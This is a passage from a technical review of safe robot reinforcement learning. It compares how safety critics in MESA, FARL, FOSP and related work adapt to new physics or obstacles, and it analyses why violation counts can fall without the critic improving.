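Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *MESA*, did change the physics, though only in simulation. Their method has three phases:

1. A safety critic trains on recordings from several simulated environments with different physics.
2. The critic takes some further training steps on a much smaller set of recordings from a new environment. The recovery policy trains on the same recordings.
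3. The agent learns a task in the new environment with Recovery RL, which keeps updating both the critic and the recovery policy.

The first phase uses meta-learning, which trains a network to be easy to retrain. If $L_i$ is the critic's loss in environment $i$ and $\psi$ stands for the network's weights, the algorithm looks for

$$\min_\psi\ \mathbb{E}_i\left[L_i\big(\psi-\eta\,\nabla L_i(\psi)\big)\right]$$

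The expression in the inner brackets is the network after one training step of size $\eta$ in environment $i$. The algorithm therefore evaluates the starting weights by how well the critic performs *after* it has adapted.

If a critic had to learn only a single score, this would be no better than pooling all the data. One training step shrinks the squared error by the same factor in every environment, so the best starting score is still the average. The benefit must therefore come from how the network links states. With suitable starting weights, a few slips on a new floor could raise the scores of many other states in which the robot depends on grip.

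The amount of data for the second phase varied widely between tasks.

| Simulated task | What differs in the new environment | Transitions for adaptation | Violations among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two navigation tasks | How actions move the agent | About 100 and 200 | 15 and 36 |
| Pole balancing | A longer pole than any in training | 1,000 | 200 |
| Two-legged runner | A joint without power | 40,000 | 2,400 |
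| Four-legged runner | A joint without power | 40,000 | 11,200 |

Luo and colleagues ran each method with five random seeds. MESA reduced violations by up to half relative to the comparison methods, with similar task performance. The most informative comparison was with a critic trained first on the pooled data from all the environments and then on the new recordings, which is similar to combining domain randomization with fine-tuning. This simpler critic was nearly as safe as MESA in navigation, and the methods were comparable in pole balancing. MESA's advantage was largest for the two runners with a disabled joint.

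Luo and colleagues suggest that pooling works in the navigation tasks because changing the physics hardly changes which behaviour is safe. A runner that loses a joint, however, may need to move quite differently to stay upright. The pooled critic then starts from a compromise between environments where different behaviours are safe, so it has more to unlearn.

In tests with smaller datasets, a quarter of the original data, or 10,000 transitions, was enough for the two-legged runner, but performance fell with an eighth or less. A robot recording 50 transitions per second would collect 10,000 in just over three minutes, but about 600 of them would be violations at the original dataset's violation rate. The original data came from random actions, and recording continued after each violation. The runner could therefore keep thrashing about with its head on the ground, which a real robot might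 not survive.

In another test, the joints kept 50% to 95% of their normal power, although the critic had trained only on joints with no power. MESA again had fewer violations than the pooled critic. This is encouraging for robots with worn motors, whose exact condition simulators are unlikely to include.

The experiments don't show how much the online updates contributed, because no version adapted to the new recordings and then stayed frozen.

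### A more realistic simulator before the robot

The "Lab" stage that Hsu and colleagues place before the real robot almost certainly used a more realistic simulator rather than a physical lab, because they describe indoor environments with "varying degrees of photorealism" and mention hardware only for the final tests.

Training in the Lab stage can correct for differences between the first simulator and the second. But an error that both simulators share, such as too much grip under the quadruped's feet, carries over to the robot, where the critic is no longer updated.

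Hsu and colleagues ran the quadruped three times in each of ten real indoor spaces, using the critic only to determine when the backup policy took over. They also compared their critic with those of SQRL and Recovery RL, which learn from a yes-or-no violation signal. Their critic learns from a continuous measure of how close the robot comes to failure, so it can learn from near-misses as well as collisions. They report that it marked a thicker unsafe region around obstacles and significantly reduced violations, both in Lab training and on the real robot.

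A thicker unsafe region gives earlier warnings, but it could also produce more false alarms. The drop in violations therefore shows that this critic protected the robot better, but not that its scores were more accurate.

Hsu and colleagues also calculate lower bounds of 70–90% on performance and safety in unseen environments. These PAC-Bayes bounds use results from a sample of training environments to bound how badly a policy can do on average in new ones, normally assuming that both come from the same distribution. Real rooms do not come from a distribution of simulated rooms, so the bounds do not cover the dynamics gap.

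### A frozen critic on a real arm

In *Failure-Aware RL*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) train their critic on recordings and deliberately stop updating it when the robot starts to learn. Their method, FARL, targets failures that need a person to step in, such as a broken object or a ball that has rolled out of reach.

FARL's critic is a world model, a network that predicts how the robot and its surroundings will change after an action. To score an action, the world model imagines the next $H$ steps and adds up the violations it predicts, with later ones counting for less:

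$$C_H(s_t,a_t)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=t}^{t+H}\gamma_{\text{risk}}^{\,i-t}\,\hat c_i\right]$$

Here $\hat c_i$ is the violation predicted for step $i$. If the sum is above the threshold, a recovery policy takes over. Only the task policy learns online. Li and colleagues keep the recovery policy fixed because they have too little failure data, and they observed that exploration was safer when they did so.

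A frozen world model has an advantage over a frozen Q-function because its imagined steps use the current task policy, so the risk score changes as that policy learns. A frozen Q-function's scores would still reflect the controllers in its training data. But if the floor or the motors change, the frozen world model still predicts steps using the old physics.

**Simulated tests.** FailureBench, the benchmark Li and colleagues built for FARL, has four robot-arm tasks with failures of this kind. For each task, they pretrained on 20 demonstrations, 120 recoveries from near-failures, and 20,000 to 200,000 transitions from failing runs. They produced the failures by adding noise to the pretrained task policy, so that they would resemble the failures the policy was likely to have while learning. The task policy then learned for a million steps.

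On average, FARL had 43.6% fewer episodes with failures than Uni-O4, the same learning method without a safety critic. Li and colleagues also replaced the world model with a Q-function critic like the one in Recovery RL.

| Simulated task | Failure episodes with world model | Failure episodes with Q-function critic |
|---|---|---|
| Push a puck within a boundary | 951 | 1,251 |
| Hit a ball within a boundary | 879 | 1,687 |
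| Push a fragile object past a wall | 3,393 | 4,234 |
| Push an object around a vase | 1,915 | 2,175 |

The world model did best where a ball could keep rolling after the robot had touched it. The difference in the vase task is well within the variation between runs. Li and colleagues don't say whether the Q-function critic kept learning online, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of a world model from the effect of freezing the critic.

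**Tests on the robot.** For three similar tasks on a Franka arm, the pretraining data came from the arm itself. People operated it by remote control to make 40 to 80 recordings of each type, including deliberate failures. Recording took 30 to 60 minutes per task. The task policy then trained for 50 episodes on each task.

FARL reduced the number of state-action pairs in failure by an average of 73.1% compared with Uni-O4. At the arm's control rate of about five steps per second, a two-second failure would count as much as ten one-step failures, so the number of failures that needed a person to intervene could have fallen by more or less than 73.1%.

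The recovery policy didn't stop the arm from learning. FARL's reward rose by an average of 11.3% from its starting level, compared with 15% for Uni-O4. Uni-O4 started lower on all three tasks, and FARL finished with a higher reward than Uni-O4 on two of them.

These results show that a critic trained on about an hour of real data can protect an arm for 50 episodes without updates. The robot tests didn't include an updated critic, so they don't show that freezing is the best choice. The critic was also trained on data from the same arm, so it had no dynamics gap to correct. Li and colleagues prove that replacing risky actions helps the task policy learn, but their proof assumes that the system identifies risky actions without missed warnings or false alarms.

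### Updating on the robot when the obstacles change

Cao, Xin and colleagues (2025) update their system, *FOSP*, on a real robot. It learns from camera images and has a world model, but no threshold or recovery policy. Instead, its cost critic and an estimate of the chance of ever reaching a violation guide the policy's training.

When fine-tuning begins, FOSP freezes the pretrained policy and trains a new one beside it. Each policy proposes an action, and the robot picks one at random, with odds that depend on the critics:

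$$P(a_k)\propto\exp\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}\left[\frac{Q_{\text{reward}}(s,a_k)}{Q_{\max}}-\frac{Q_{\text{cost}}(s,a_k)}{C_{\max}}\right]\right)$$

The denominators scale the reward and cost by their largest possible values. On the robot, reward and cost are each 0 or 1 at every step, so the expression in square brackets lies between −1 and 1. Taken literally, the published setting of $\alpha=10$ makes the choice almost random, because the better action has only a 55% chance of being chosen even when the difference is as large as possible. The critics would then protect the robot mainly by improving the new policy, and hardly at all by rejecting its bad actions.

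Cao and colleagues tested FOSP on a real Franka arm that had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. They pretrained FOSP on real recordings of successes, collisions and failed attempts, then changed the shape of the obstacles or the target, or added obstacles. They fine-tuned FOSP with 40 updates, apparently one after each attempt. They report the following rates over 20 tests per task.

| New task | Violations before fine-tuning | Violations during | Violations after | Success before | Success after |
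|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 40% | 20% | 40% | 65% |
| 2 | 50% | 45% | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| 3 | 60% | 40% | 20% | 20% | 50% |

Over the three tasks, violations fell from 32 in 60 tests to 14 in 60, which is very unlikely to be due to chance, although the drop in task 2 alone could be. During fine-tuning, the arm still hit obstacles in 40–45% of attempts. The claim in an appendix that FOSP can learn with "zero constraint violations" conflicts with these figures. The same appendix compares FOSP on the robot with SafeDreamer, another safe-learning method with a world model, but it shows pictures of individual runs and gives no violation rates.

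The arm moved as it had during pretraining, so the updates mainly had to teach the system to deal with unfamiliar objects. A simulation-trained critic may instead recognise an obstacle correctly but misjudge how far the robot will slide towards it. The robot's images could look normal until it starts to slide, so 40 attempts might contain few examples of the error.

In simulation, Cao and colleagues pretrained FOSP on 600 recordings, 200 each from a safe, an unsafe and a random policy. Over 500,000 steps of fine-tuning, its average cost fell on all five tasks, to a mean of 0.54, compared with 0.91 for Recovery RL and 1.01 for SafeDreamer. In one navigation task, though, FOSP's cost rose from 1.5 to 3.4 in the first 20,000 steps before later falling to 0.2.

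The mix of recordings determined which way the system erred. When all the recordings were safe, the world model learned to predict no danger anywhere, and the policy ignored dangerous areas. When they were all unsafe, the model predicted danger so widely that the policy stopped doing its task. Adding recordings of random behaviour to either set reduced the problem.

A robot that rarely fails collects data much like the all-safe set, which is another reason to keep old failures in the replay buffer.

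### Fewer violations with the same inaccurate critic

All these studies measure safety mainly by the number of violations, but that number also depends on the task policy, which was usually learning as well.

| Study | Where the critic first learned | Critic during or between tests | Task policy during or between tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thananjeyan and colleagues, block extraction | Simulation | Learning, except in the ablation | Learning |
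| Thananjeyan and colleagues, da Vinci | Real robot | Learning | Learning |
| Luo and colleagues | Simulation | Learning | Learning |
| Hsu and colleagues, real rooms | Simulation | Frozen | Frozen |
| Li and colleagues, Franka | Real robot | Frozen | Learning |
| Cao and colleagues, Franka | Real robot | Learning | Learning |

Suppose a robot can cross a room on carpet, where it falls in 2% of crossings, or take a shortcut over a polished floor, where it falls in 30%. Its critic scores the carpet correctly but gives the shortcut a risk of only 10%. The risk discount is 1, so these scores are probabilities. At first, the task policy takes the shortcut half the time. Because falls reduce its reward, it then learns to take the shortcut only 5% of the time. The critic stays frozen throughout.

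| Per 100 crossings | Before the policy improves | After |
|---|---|---|
| Falls that the critic predicts | 6 | 2.4 |
| Actual falls | 16 | 3.4 |
| Critic's error on the shortcut | 20 percentage points | 20 percentage points |

Falls drop by 79%, although the critic has learned nothing. Its average calibration error over all crossings also drops, from 10 percentage points to 1, because the robot now rarely takes the shortcut, where the critic's predictions are wrong. If a later task requires the shortcut, the original danger returns.

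A robot also commits fewer violations when it is inactive. Luo and colleagues give this as the reason the comparison method CARL was safe in MESA's tests with disabled joints.

Better calibration can increase safety violations. Suppose a robot rejects any route that its critic scores above a 10% risk of falling. If the critic scores a route at 40% when the true risk is 5%, the robot avoids it and uses another route with a 2% risk. Once new data correct the score, the robot can take the first route, and it may fall more often. The critic is now more accurate, and the extra falls are acceptable if the engineer chose the right threshold.

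Luo and colleagues say that online updates keep the critic "calibrated with the learned task policy". This is plausible because the critic learns from what that policy does. However, their experiments measure reward and violations, and don't compare the critic's risk scores with outcomes.

To test the critic itself, researchers could save one copy before the robot starts learning and another afterwards. They would then freeze the final controller, run it for new episodes, and score the same actions with both copies. If the later copy's scores are closer to the discounted outcomes, especially for the riskiest actions, the robot's data have improved the critic's calibration.

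A second experiment could show why violations decreased by testing each critic, old and new, with each task policy, old and new. If the robot falls in 16 of 100 episodes with the old policy and old critic, 4 with the new policy and old critic, and 3 with the new policy and new critic, then nearly all of the improvement came from the policy.
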